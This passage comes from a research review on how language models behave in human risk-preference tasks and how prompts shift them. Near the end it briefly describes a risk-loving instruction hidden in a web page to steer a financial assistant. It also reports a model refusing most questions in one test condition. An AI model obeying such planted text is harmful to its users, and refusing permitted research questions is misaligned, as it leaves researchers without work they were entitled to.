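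MoRA also depends on how much a model's answers vary between trials. If the cautious prompt makes a model answer 8 in half the trials and 2 in the other half, while the adventurous prompt always makes it answer 2, the average shift is three safe choices and MoRA is about 1.22. A model that moves by exactly three rows every time has the same average shift but a MoRA of about 1.73. MoRA is a distance and cannot be negative, so when the prompt has no effect, chance differences between trials can only raise it above zero. A model that picked a random row every time, whatever the prompt, would typically score about 0.3 with 35 trials per prompt.

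### What the models did

Most of the models' risk aversion changed substantially in the intended direction. The exceptions were DeepSeek-chat, which took more risk when instructed to avoid it, and the smaller Llama model, which hardly changed.

Which of these two models counts as the least manipulable depends on the distance D. Mazyaki and colleagues rank DeepSeek-chat last on an "ordinary distance" and the smaller Llama last on the Euclidean one. They don't define the ordinary distance, but they note that the difference between the two lists can be negative, so it is presumably a signed difference. They acknowledge that the choice of distance affects the ranking and suggest exploring other metrics. The signed change in safe choices is an obvious candidate. If someone tells an assistant to be careful with her savings, a large shift in the wrong direction is worse than no shift, but the Euclidean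 MoRA would count that shift in the model's favor.

DeepSeek-chat's reversal may be related to the reply format. On this list, more caution means a higher row number, and the model has to work that out and reply with only the number. DeepSeek-reasoner, which reasons before answering, got the direction right. DeepSeek-chat may therefore have understood the instruction but picked the wrong end of the list. It is impossible to tell from a single number whether this happened or the model misread "risk-avoiding".

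The smaller Llama probably also had trouble with the format. It gave what the researchers call unwanted answers to 138 of 450 requests (about 31%), while six of the other nine models gave none. The paper does not explain how these answers affected the averages.

Asking for a row number also hides inconsistent answers. If a model made the ten choices separately, it might switch back to option A, but here it returns only one number, and the researchers use it to fill in a consistent set of answers. The model also cannot report choosing A in all ten rows, which would be another sign of error.

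The GPT-5 models were close to risk neutral, and contexts such as gender made little difference to them. When asked to explain its choices, GPT answered that option B has the higher expected value from decision 5 onwards, a common justification among the models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that successive OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed number of tokens, and estimated the guaranteed amount at which each model was indifferent. For the full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk neutral on their scale of whole tokens.

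They also rewrote the prompt in 37 ways and added 31 different sentences to it, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. After they excluded the most variable fifth of the results, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers did not change under either kind of edit. Claude Opus 5, the exception among the four newest models they tested this way, shifted its answers by almost a whole token. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that most recent models are stable because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. That would explain why GPT-5's answers hardly changed when it played a woman or a man, but it would also make the stability weak evidence of a stable attitude to risk.

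Results on gender were mixed. Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and DeepSeek-reasoner made more cautious choices as women than as men, Grok-3 may have done the opposite, and the Llama models varied. Mazyaki and colleagues count greater caution as women as agreement with human behaviour, citing research in which women are more risk averse. On the Holt–Laury list, however, women and men differ by only about a quarter of one safe choice. A model with a much larger gap is closer to a common belief about women and risk than to how people actually answer the list.

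### Does a low DHRA mean that a model is like people?

By company, Meta's models came closest to the human averages, followed by those of DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Mazyaki and colleagues consider DHRA an effective way to rank models. But one of Meta's two models is the Llama that hardly responded to instructions and often failed to give a usable answer. It stayed near the human averages in most conditions partly because its answers changed so little.

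Holt and Laury's low-stakes results allow a rough check of which answers score well on DHRA. If everyone in that experiment switched only once, 92% of people chose option A in decision 4, 66% in decision 5, 40% in decision 6 and 17% in decision 7. A model that always answers 5, the risk-neutral reply, is then about 0.80 from the human averages. A model that always answers 6 is 0.56 away, the smallest distance for any constant answer. A program that picks a row at random is 0.55 away.

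By this measure, random answers are slightly closer to the human averages than the best consistent answer is, and much closer than risk-neutral answers are. The human averages change gradually from decision to decision because different people switch at different rows. A single model can match this pattern only by giving different answers to the same question. DHRA cannot rule out that Meta's ranking came from noise, though this doesn't prove that it did. A fairer comparison would look at the spread of answers as well as the average, and separate variation between people from variation within one respondent.

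### Following an instruction and having a preference

A program with three rules could get the maximum MoRA of 3. It answers 10 if the prompt contains "risk-avoiding" and 1 if the prompt contains "loves to take risks". Otherwise it calculates the expected values and answers 5. Its answers don't change with gender or nationality, and it could truthfully explain its usual answer by expected value. Few people would say that it has an attitude to risk, let alone one that a prompt can change.

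Language models are far more complicated than this, but MoRA alone cannot show that they differ from it in the relevant way. The prompt, unlike a hormone or a magnetic pulse, contains the answer, so a high score may show only that the model understood the request and could express it as a row number.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) provides evidence that language models' risk scores depend on instruction-following. The study used the Grable–Lytton scale, a 13-item multiple-choice questionnaire widely used in financial planning, on which higher totals mean more tolerance of risk. One item offers a game-show contestant a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, scored 1 to 4 in that order. The researchers wrote neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts, with five phrasings of each, and averaged the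 total score over 20 runs.

| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 9.9 |

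The instruction-tuned Llama has nearly three times the range of its base model, though their scores under the neutral prompt differ by only about two points. The instruction-tuned Qwen also has a wider range than its base model, but the difference is smaller. Since instruction tuning trains a model to do what users ask, the range seems to measure, at least in part, how well a model follows instructions.

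Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hardly moved on the Holt–Laury list, but its questionnaire score rose from 14.7, close to the minimum of 13, to 42.2, which the scale labels "high". The two experiments used different prompts, but the most likely reason for the difference is that the riskier answer is easy to recognise in a questionnaire item and has to be worked out when the reply is a row number. Whatever the reason, it would be wrong to call this model hard to manipulate without naming the test.

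The distinction between obeying a prompt and preferring caution may not matter for a machine. An assistant always acts under some prompt, and a company that wants cautious financial advice cares about the advice, whatever produces it. This is a good reason to measure manipulability, but MoRA would then be a measure of control. It would be useful only if the same prompt also made the model more cautious in the work the company actually gives it, and ten lottery choices in the same conversation provide little evidence of that.

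Nobody has also given the two risk prompts to a group of people, so we can't tell whether a MoRA of 2.45 is high by human standards. The shift of six safe choices isn't directly comparable to the two extra safe choices that people made when Holt and Laury multiplied real payments by 90, because raising the stakes is a different treatment from telling people how to answer. A proper comparison would give people the same two instructions, which would be easy to do.

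Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that their results show a need to refine "bio-centric measures of manipulability", but they never define the term. It most plausibly means measures that researchers designed for and validated on humans, with scores interpreted using human data. The Holt–Laury list fits this description. DHRA fits it in part, since it compares models' answers with humans'. MoRA borrows a human task but has no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to see how it could be refined in a "bio-centric" direction without first collecting some.

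### The starting point

MoRA compares a model's answers under two opposite prompts but does not include its answers without either prompt. A model that moves equally in both directions could therefore get the same score as one that responds to only one of the prompts.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, found a case of the second kind. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the seller in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is higher. A high reserve price is a gamble because it can raise the payment or leave the item unsold. Each model played 40 sellers, whose profiles came from real participants in an earlier experiment, and each seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100 in each of 60 rounds.

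Instructions to seek risk raised the reserve prices, while instructions to avoid risk barely changed them. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are cautious by default, and other results from the auction support this conclusion. Without instructions, the models set average reserve prices between 16 and 23, compared with 27 for the human sellers, and GPT-4o made a sale in nearly 90% of rounds.

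Results from their second task make a general default less likely. In the newsvendor problem, a seller decides how many newspapers to order before knowing how many customers will come, so a larger order is riskier. Without instructions, the models ordered close to the profit-maximising quantity. Risk-averse instructions lowered their orders, and risk-seeking instructions raised them. The same models therefore had room to become more cautious in this task, but almost none in the first.

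A user who wanted a more careful seller in the auction would see almost no difference, but a reader given only a MoRA-style distance between the two instructed conditions could conclude that a user can push the models either way. Reporting two signed changes from the uninstructed answer would avoid this problem. Mazyaki and colleagues already have the data to do this because they ran the list without any context. Feng and colleagues also compared the models with human sellers and found that the models' prices varied much less, though as in the MoRA study, no human group received the risk instructions.

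### Setting a particular level of risk aversion

An investor may have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 0.7, for example, and want an assistant to act accordingly. She rarely wants one that avoids risk regardless of the potential gain. Moving a model between two extremes does not show that a prompt can put it at a chosen point between them.

Wang and colleagues generated lottery choices from a known utility function, put up to 40 of them in the prompt as examples, and asked the model to continue in the same way. More examples did not make the model's choices on new lotteries match that function any better. The researchers conclude that prompts adjust risk attitudes qualitatively but not quantitatively. They had much more success with further training.

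Varying the strength of the instruction has worked better. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) wrote seven prompts ranging from extreme risk seeking (−3) through neutrality (0) to extreme risk aversion (+3). Under each prompt, they estimated a model's position on the same scale from its answers to about 350 multiple-choice problems. One problem offers a researcher $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. They measured a model's steerability as the correlation (r) between the prompted level and the estimated level. For risk aversion, it was 0.90 or higher in 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Qwen 3-4B-T, a small reasoning model, at 0.41. Its estimated risk aversion did not rise steadily from one prompt to the next.

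Unlike the Euclidean MoRA, this correlation has a sign, so a model that moved steadily the wrong way would score close to −1. It also uses the intermediate levels. But it does not depend on how far the model moves. A model whose estimated level goes from −0.3 to +0.3 in equal steps has an r of exactly 1, the same as a model that goes from −3 to +3 in equal steps. The slope, or how much the estimated level changes per step in the prompt, would measure this distance.

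Emotional prompts are closer to the experiments on people because they do not specify which option to choose. In people, anger tends to increase risk taking and fear tends to reduce it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that emotional prompts often cause large shifts in models' choices between a sure gain and a lottery, and that the size of the shift is hard to control. Milder wording did not reliably produce a smaller effect. Adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations gave a smoother response, with stronger steering producing larger shifts.

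These results conflict less than they seem to. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues named the levels in their prompts, so the model was told how far to shift its answers. In the other two cases, the model had to infer the right amount from examples or from a mood, and did so badly. This again suggests that prompts work best when they state the answer the researcher wants.

### Should an assistant be easy to move?

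Mazyaki and colleagues argue that a model that does not respond to risk prompts may be an inadequate assistant because it cannot represent its user's preferences. They give two examples of harm: an assistant that nudges people towards risky decisions and one that makes them too careful. Users should be able to correct an assistant's own tendency if it is wrong for them.

A model that represents someone also has to arrive at the right risk attitude for that person, which MoRA does not test. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure aimed at this, the Risk Disparity Score, which assesses whether a model's answers show a level of risk aversion or risk seeking appropriate to its persona. Models made reasonable decisions in simple personalised situations and did worse in more complex economic ones. A model that jumps from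 row 1 to row 10 would have a perfect MoRA but might still do badly on the Risk Disparity Score, since few personas call for either extreme. Deciding what level is appropriate is hard. For a retired teacher or a young entrepreneur, the answer depends on data about people or on a researcher's assumptions, which can easily be stereotypes.

Some models already choose more cautiously when they decide for someone else. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between guaranteed and risky amounts of tokens, both for themselves and for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. The guaranteed amount that Kimi K3 valued equally with the gamble fell from 9.60 tokens to 7.76 when it chose for the human, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not noticeably change. The added caution is a guess about people in general, and it suits a cautious user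 better than an adventurous one. A Kimi K3 user who enjoys risk would need to say so, and would then benefit if the model had a high MoRA.

But manipulability also benefits anyone else who can write into the prompt. A broker that earns commission on risky products could tell its assistant to love risk without informing customers. Someone could also hide the same instruction in a web page that the assistant reads while comparing investments. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that their method can also test how well a model resists manipulation, in which case a low score is good.

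So whether a high MoRA is desirable depends on who gives the instruction, and Mazyaki and colleagues did not vary this. An experiment could put the risk-loving sentence in the user's message in one condition and in a document the user asks the model to summarise in another. A good assistant would follow the sentence only when it came from the user.

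## What do language models do in risk tasks designed for people?

When language models aren't told to seek or avoid risk, some researchers find them more cautious than people, while others find that they pick the option with the highest expected value. The studies used different tasks and models from different years, which explains much of the disagreement. In several cases it is also unclear whether a cautious answer has anything to do with risk.

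### Fifty models on five tasks

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tasks, 100 times each. Many of the models were small open ones from 2023 and 2024. The tasks were:

- choosing a label: risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving
- rating one's willingness to take risks from 0 to 10
- deciding how much of $10 to put into a gamble, a version of the Investment Game
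- picking one of six lotteries, from a certain payoff of 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70, a version of Eckel and Grossman's task
- dividing money between a stock-market fund and Treasury bonds

The models differed widely. Average ratings of willingness to take risks ranged from 0 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.11 for Zephyr-7B-Beta, and in the Investment Game some models invested everything and others invested little or nothing.

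Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". Their evidence is that the models' ranking from most to least cautious stayed similar when they multiplied the payments by 10 and by 100. The original ranking explained between 45% and 95% of the variation in the new one, depending on the task. But the ranking would also stay the same if every model halved its investment at higher stakes, so a stable ranking doesn't show that each model's level of caution is stable.

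The labels that models chose also correlated with their behaviour in the other four tasks. In each task, models that often chose "risk-loving" took more risk, or models that often chose "risk-averse" took less, but in three tasks only one of these relationships was statistically significant.

A model that invests nothing in the Investment Game may be very cautious, or it may have read an ambiguous prompt as offering a bet that loses money on average. In the prompt, the model loses its bet with a probability of 67%, and otherwise it will "win two and a half times the amount you bet". If this means a profit of 2.5 times the bet, each dollar gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral investor would put in all $10. If it means getting back 2.5 times the bet in total, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and the same investor would put in nothing.

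### Does training a model to be ethical make it cautious?

Ouyang and colleagues found that models placed higher in a public ranking of model safety also tended to be more risk averse. The relationship was weak, with the safety ranking explaining about 9% of the variation in the risk-aversion ranking on the questionnaire. Safer models may also be newer, larger or from different companies, so the correlation alone cannot show that safety training causes caution.

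To test for causation, the researchers changed the ethics of individual models by fine-tuning them, which means giving them a short round of extra training on a small set of examples. The examples came from a standard collection of 178 exchanges about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, each with a good and a bad answer. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good answer is a refusal. The researchers compared each model with its own earlier version, so differences in size, design or original training text could not explain the result.

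They looked most closely at a 7-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral, which began with few ethical constraints:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness questions answered well | 56% | 100% |
| Helpfulness questions answered well | 50% | 95% |
| Honesty questions answered well | 47% | 100% |
| Willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount invested out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
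| Lottery chosen (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Allocation to the stock-market fund (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model in the same way and fitted a line through the changes:

change in risk taking = a + b × change in ethics score

If ethics training causes caution, the models whose ethics scores rose most should have become the most cautious. GPT-4o should have changed least, because it already answered over 90% of the ethics questions well. The researchers report that a 10% increase in the ethics score reduced risk taking by 2% to 8%. Scores on intelligence questions fell only slightly, from 83% to 79% for GPT-4o and from 29% to 25% for Mistral, so the training does not seem to have altered the models' general abilities.

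This is good evidence that the fine-tuning made the models more cautious, but weaker evidence that ethics was the reason. Although the researchers ran 500 trials per model, each model has only one change in its ethics score, so the slope b depends on five data points. Mistral's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the training changed more than its ethics. Fine-tuning the same models on 178 morally neutral exchanges would show how much of the shift comes from the ethical content.

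Ouyang and colleagues also argue that the caution is hard to undo. When they told the original Mistral model to be risk-averse, it invested $1.78 on average, and when they told it to be risk-loving, it invested $8.16. The fully fine-tuned version invested nothing under either instruction. It may have acquired a deep aversion to risk, or it may have stopped using the instruction. However, a version trained only on harmlessness went from $0.10 to $9.00, a wider range than the original's, so by a measure like MoRA, harmlessness training made this model easier to shift with instructions.

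### Playing survey respondents in four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's lottery choices with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1-mini, which reasons first. The human choices came from earlier surveys of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. For each respondent, the researchers told the model to play someone of the same age, gender, education, income and city, without mentioning the person's attitude to risk, and then gave it the same lotteries.

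They estimated the coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, from the choices:

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One of the Sydney lotteries gives an even chance of 20 or 0.5, so its expected value is 10.25. At the respondents' average r, this lottery is worth about as much as a guaranteed 7.3. At o1-mini's r it is worth about 5.6, and at GPT-4o's only about 1.7.

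GPT-4o was more risk averse than the respondents in every city. In Hong Kong, o1-mini was less risk averse than the respondents, although the paper's abstract describes both models as more risk averse. o1-mini's estimates were closer than GPT-4o's to the human ones in every city, but the difference between the models was not significant in Dhaka. Song and colleagues suggest that the Dhaka sample, mainly taxi drivers, was too uniform for o1-mini to show an advantage. They also note that the distribution of the models' estimates had a similar shape in all four cities, while the human distribution varied. The models seem to have portrayed everyone as cautious in much the same way.

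When Song and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing, both models moved further from the human answers, although most of the original respondents had answered in Chinese. They think the reason may be that the models learned mostly from English text. GPT-4o changed most in Nanjing, where its r rose from 0.357 to 0.951. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's original payments, so this is roughly an increase from five safe choices to seven. Holt and Laury produced a similar increase in people by multiplying real payments by 90.

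### Cumulative prospect theory and personality prompts

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, analysed models' choices with cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed because people often violate expected utility theory. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. They mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, and they distort probabilities:

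v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here v is the value of an outcome and w is the weight a person gives to a probability p. "Cumulative" means that the weights apply to the chance of doing at least as well (or as badly) as a given outcome. For a typical person, Tversky and Kahneman estimated an α of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and, for gains, a γ of 0.61. With these values, losing $100 matters as much as winning about $251. A 10% chance of a gain counts as about 19%, and a 90% chance as about 71%.

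The same person can therefore be both risk seeking and risk averse. With these parameter values, a 10% chance of $100 is worth about $15 to them, more than its expected value of $10. A 90% chance of $100 is worth about $68, much less than its expected value of $90. If α, λ and γ all equal 1, the person maximises expected value.

Most of the models Hartley and colleagues tested were close to this last case, which they describe as risk-neutral and rational. They then used prompts to change the Big Five traits of several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. Openness had the most influence on risk taking, as it does in people. The link between personality and risk was inconsistent in less advanced models. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, showed no bias.

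Hartley and colleagues interpret the openness result as evidence that advanced models reproduce human patterns. The result could also come from the meaning of the words, since someone "adventurous" or "curious" sounds like a person who takes risks. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared Big Five prompts with direct descriptions such as "moderately risk-tolerant". An estimated risk parameter ranged from 0.00 to 1.35 with the direct descriptions and from 0.07 to 0.92 with the Big Five prompts. The Big Five prompts also changed parameters that describe learning, which they were not supposed to affect. In people, correlations between traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20, so a very strong effect of personality on a model's choices would be a reason to doubt that the model resembles people.

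### The newest models

Most models from 2026 are close to risk neutral in small lotteries, as in the 20-token gamble that Mikaelson and colleagues used to compare OpenAI's models. The models were less risk neutral when the researchers varied the stakes, the consequences and the story around the choice.

They offered each model a gamble that paid either half or one and a half times some amount, with equal probability, and varied that amount from $10 to $10 million. They then estimated the guaranteed sum that each model treated as equivalent to the gamble by asking about each of 41 possible sums 50 times. The table shows how far this sum fell below the gamble's expected value. The values of r in brackets would produce the same discount under constant relative risk aversion.

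| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% (0.75) | about 24% (1.9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% (0.4) | about 15% (1.1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% (0.4) | about 15% (1.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% (0) | about 8% (0.6) |

GPT-5.6 Sol would count as risk neutral in one experiment and risk averse in another that differed only in the size of the payments. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

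The four models in the table became more cautious as hypothetical stakes rose, whereas Holt and Laury's participants did so only when the money was real. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from text about people, or that safety training may have taught them to be careful when a decision has large consequences. If the first explanation is right, the models are applying to hypothetical choices a pattern that people show only with real money.

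Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that their final number of tokens would have consequences, such as determining how many processors a model would receive or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness. This produced 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 of them towards caution. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to the stated consequences. The researchers take no position on whether any model treated them as real.

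Finally, they put the lotteries into 13 realistic stories. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fixed return, such as 5.5% a year, and an even chance of 12% or 2%. Most models remained nearly risk neutral in most stories, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk averse in the pension fund story, and Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six stories.

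Some of Opus 5's caution is probably not risk aversion. In one story, an AI system can choose between permission to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, although the gamble averages 45. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that human oversight catches its errors. Someone who does not want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, however comfortable they are with risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values what is at stake.

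They could not score the later Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused too many questions. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the guaranteed option came first.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery answers may not predict what models do in more agentic settings, where they carry out tasks on their own and might, for example, break a safety rule to finish one. Their lotteries also used only even chances, although the most dangerous decisions often involve a small chance of a very bad outcome.

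### The St Petersburg game

A cautious answer can match a human one without coming about in the same way. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested this on 28 models with a famous puzzle from the eighteenth century. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value is

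½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play, but people typically offer a few dollars.

Most of the models also named a finite price. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 did so, and the median was $10. At a temperature of 0, 25 did, and the median was $20. Huang and colleagues call this outcome-level resemblance. For mechanism-level resemblance, a model's price should also change as a person's would when the game changes.

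In one variation, the game stops after 20 tosses, and a player who has not seen heads by then wins 2^20 dollars, or about $1 million. The expected value is $21. A player always wins at least as much in the original game, and at least twice as much if the original reaches a twenty-first toss, so a sensible player should not offer more for the shortened game. Yet most models offered exactly $21. The median price for the original was $10 or $20, so many of them must have offered more for the shortened game.

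Another variation gave the model $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, so it could afford at most $100 per play. About half the models offered the full $100 (15 of 28 at a temperature of 0 and 13 at 0.7). A player who paid that much would usually lose most of the money, because the expected value comes mostly from extremely rare jackpots.

The researchers also changed the player's wealth and job. When the player had $10,000 instead of $100, only five models responded in the way the researchers considered human-like, offering somewhat more but not everything. When the player was a farm-produce sorter, a nurse or a computer manager, whose average wages in Washington rise in that order, most models gave prices that did not rise steadily with income.

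Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt made the results slightly more human-like. At a temperature of 0, it raised the number of human-like results across the four variations from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 did not change category. Instruction tuning also had a small effect on how human-like the results were. In three pairs of Qwen models compared before and after tuning, it lowered the price in 25 of 48 comparisons but moved only 10 of 42 results closer to the human pattern.

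Two features of the study make the models look less human than they may be. Huang and colleagues excluded models that could not work out the expected value of the original game, including Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, so the remaining models were unusually likely to calculate. They also defined a human-like response using earlier research, without giving people the same prompts. To count as human-like, a model had to offer less for the 20-toss game than for the original. A person who offered $5 for both games because she didn't expect to see 20 tails in a row would have failed.

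The $21 answers are harder to dismiss because they conflict with the prices the models gave for the original game. No single rule explains both. A player who always paid the expected value would pay any price for the original game, and a player who ignored rare jackpots would offer much less than $21 for the shorter one.

### Inequality aversion

Risk aversion is not the only economic construct that researchers have measured in models. Inequality aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes, including ones in one's own favour. A standard formula, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, gives the utility of receiving x when someone else receives y:

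U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much a person minds having less than the other person, and β how much she minds having more. (This α is unrelated to the one in prospect theory.) Suppose she can divide $10 between them however she likes. Keeping it all gives her a utility of 10 − 10β, and an equal split gives her 5, so she splits the money equally if β is above 0.5 and otherwise keeps everything.

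*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, reports that most models favour equal splits in games like this, and that their estimated inequality aversion is stronger than people's in similar experiments. When the social side of the task is hidden, their choices shift towards the larger payoff. That may be reasonable, since the task no longer appears to involve another person, but it may also mean that the models learned to split money equally whenever a question looks like a test of fairness. Unlike a person in a paid experiment, who gives up $5 by splitting equally, a model also loses no money.

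### Why do the studies disagree?

It makes a large difference whether a model can work through the calculation before answering. Ouyang and colleagues asked for only a number or a label and avoided prompts that encourage reasoning, because such prompts might change the preferences they wanted to measure. Song and colleagues told models to compare expected values but not to write down their reasoning. GPT-4o therefore had to do the arithmetic without writing it out, while o1-mini could still reason before answering. The estimated risk aversion of o1-mini was lower than GPT-4o's in all four cities.

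Mikaelson and colleagues varied this directly in OpenAI's models. The older models came closer to risk neutrality when they explained their reasoning, and also when they were given all the guaranteed amounts together instead of one at a time. Both changes make it easier to calculate and compare expected values, so some of the caution in older studies may have come from models guessing at expected values they had no room to calculate.

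Poor arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify 13,538 written explanations for choices that did not maximise expected value. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. The older models put the story ahead of the expected value more often than the newer ones did. OpenAI's models changed the most between generations. Among choices that did maximise expected value, the share of explanations that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

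*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes human risk taking as a combination of lasting preferences and adjustment to context. By that description, the newer models' consistency is not obviously more human, because a pension manager and a gambler facing the same numbers should not always make the same choice.

Familiarity with famous tasks can shift the results in either direction. In the St Petersburg game, 23 of the 28 models gave finite prices even when Huang and colleagues made them calculate the expected value first. The median price was $10 or $20, depending on the temperature. The game's paradox is that people offer little to play despite the infinite expected value, and any model trained on a large part of the internet has probably been trained on many discussions of it. In the less famous 20-toss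 version, the models mostly answered with the expected value they had calculated.

The Nanjing data may contain a similar effect. With English prompts, both of Song and colleagues' models had values of r that correspond to about five safe choices, close to the average of 5.2 in Holt and Laury's original experiment. The Nanjing respondents' average corresponds to about four. The models may have reproduced a well-known American result when the prompt included its payments, but GPT-4o was also more cautious than people in the other cities, so this could be a coincidence. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the same models a list with unfamiliar payments, chosen so that each number of safe choices still implies the same range of r.

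## Do the answers reflect a trait or the format of the question?

Two models can also get different scores on a test because they use its answer scale differently. One may tend to pick high numbers, while another tends to pick low numbers or the option labelled A, whatever the items are about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) call this tendency a response bias in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* and estimate how much of the variation between models comes from it.

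They gave 56 instruction-tuned models 29 tests of personality and risk preference. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire, and 24 came from the battery that Frey and colleagues had given to adults in Basel and Berlin. For comparison, they used answers from 20,993 people who took the questionnaire and from the 1,507 adults who took the original battery.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

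Reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool" on a neuroticism scale, make it possible to estimate the bias separately from the trait. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here x is the answer, m the midpoint of the scale and θ the respondent's trait level. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is positive for a respondent who favours high numbers and negative for one who favours low numbers. Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves a mean of θ + b on the forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

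θ = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

b = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point neuroticism scale. Both means are 4, so θ is 3, the midpoint, and b is +1. Five of the 56 models did give the same number to all 300 items.

The score that a researcher would report for this model depends on the test. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the usual scoring produces an average of θ + (1 − 2p)b:

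| Neuroticism or anxiety test | Reverse-keyed items | Score of a model that always answers 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items only | 0% | 4.0 |
| Ten-item IPIP anxiety scale | 20% | 3.6 |
| IPIP-NEO-300 neuroticism scale | 45% | 3.1 |
| Perfectly balanced test | 50% | 3.0 |
| Reverse-keyed items only | 100% | 2.0 |

The same answers suggest high neuroticism on the first test and calmness on the last. Response orthogonality is Meyer and colleagues' term for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. Trait and bias separate cleanly when that proportion is one half.

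Lottery tasks need the same kind of balance. If the risky option is A in some problems and B in others, a respondent who likes risk has to switch letters, while one who merely prefers the letter B keeps choosing B.

### How much of the variation is bias?

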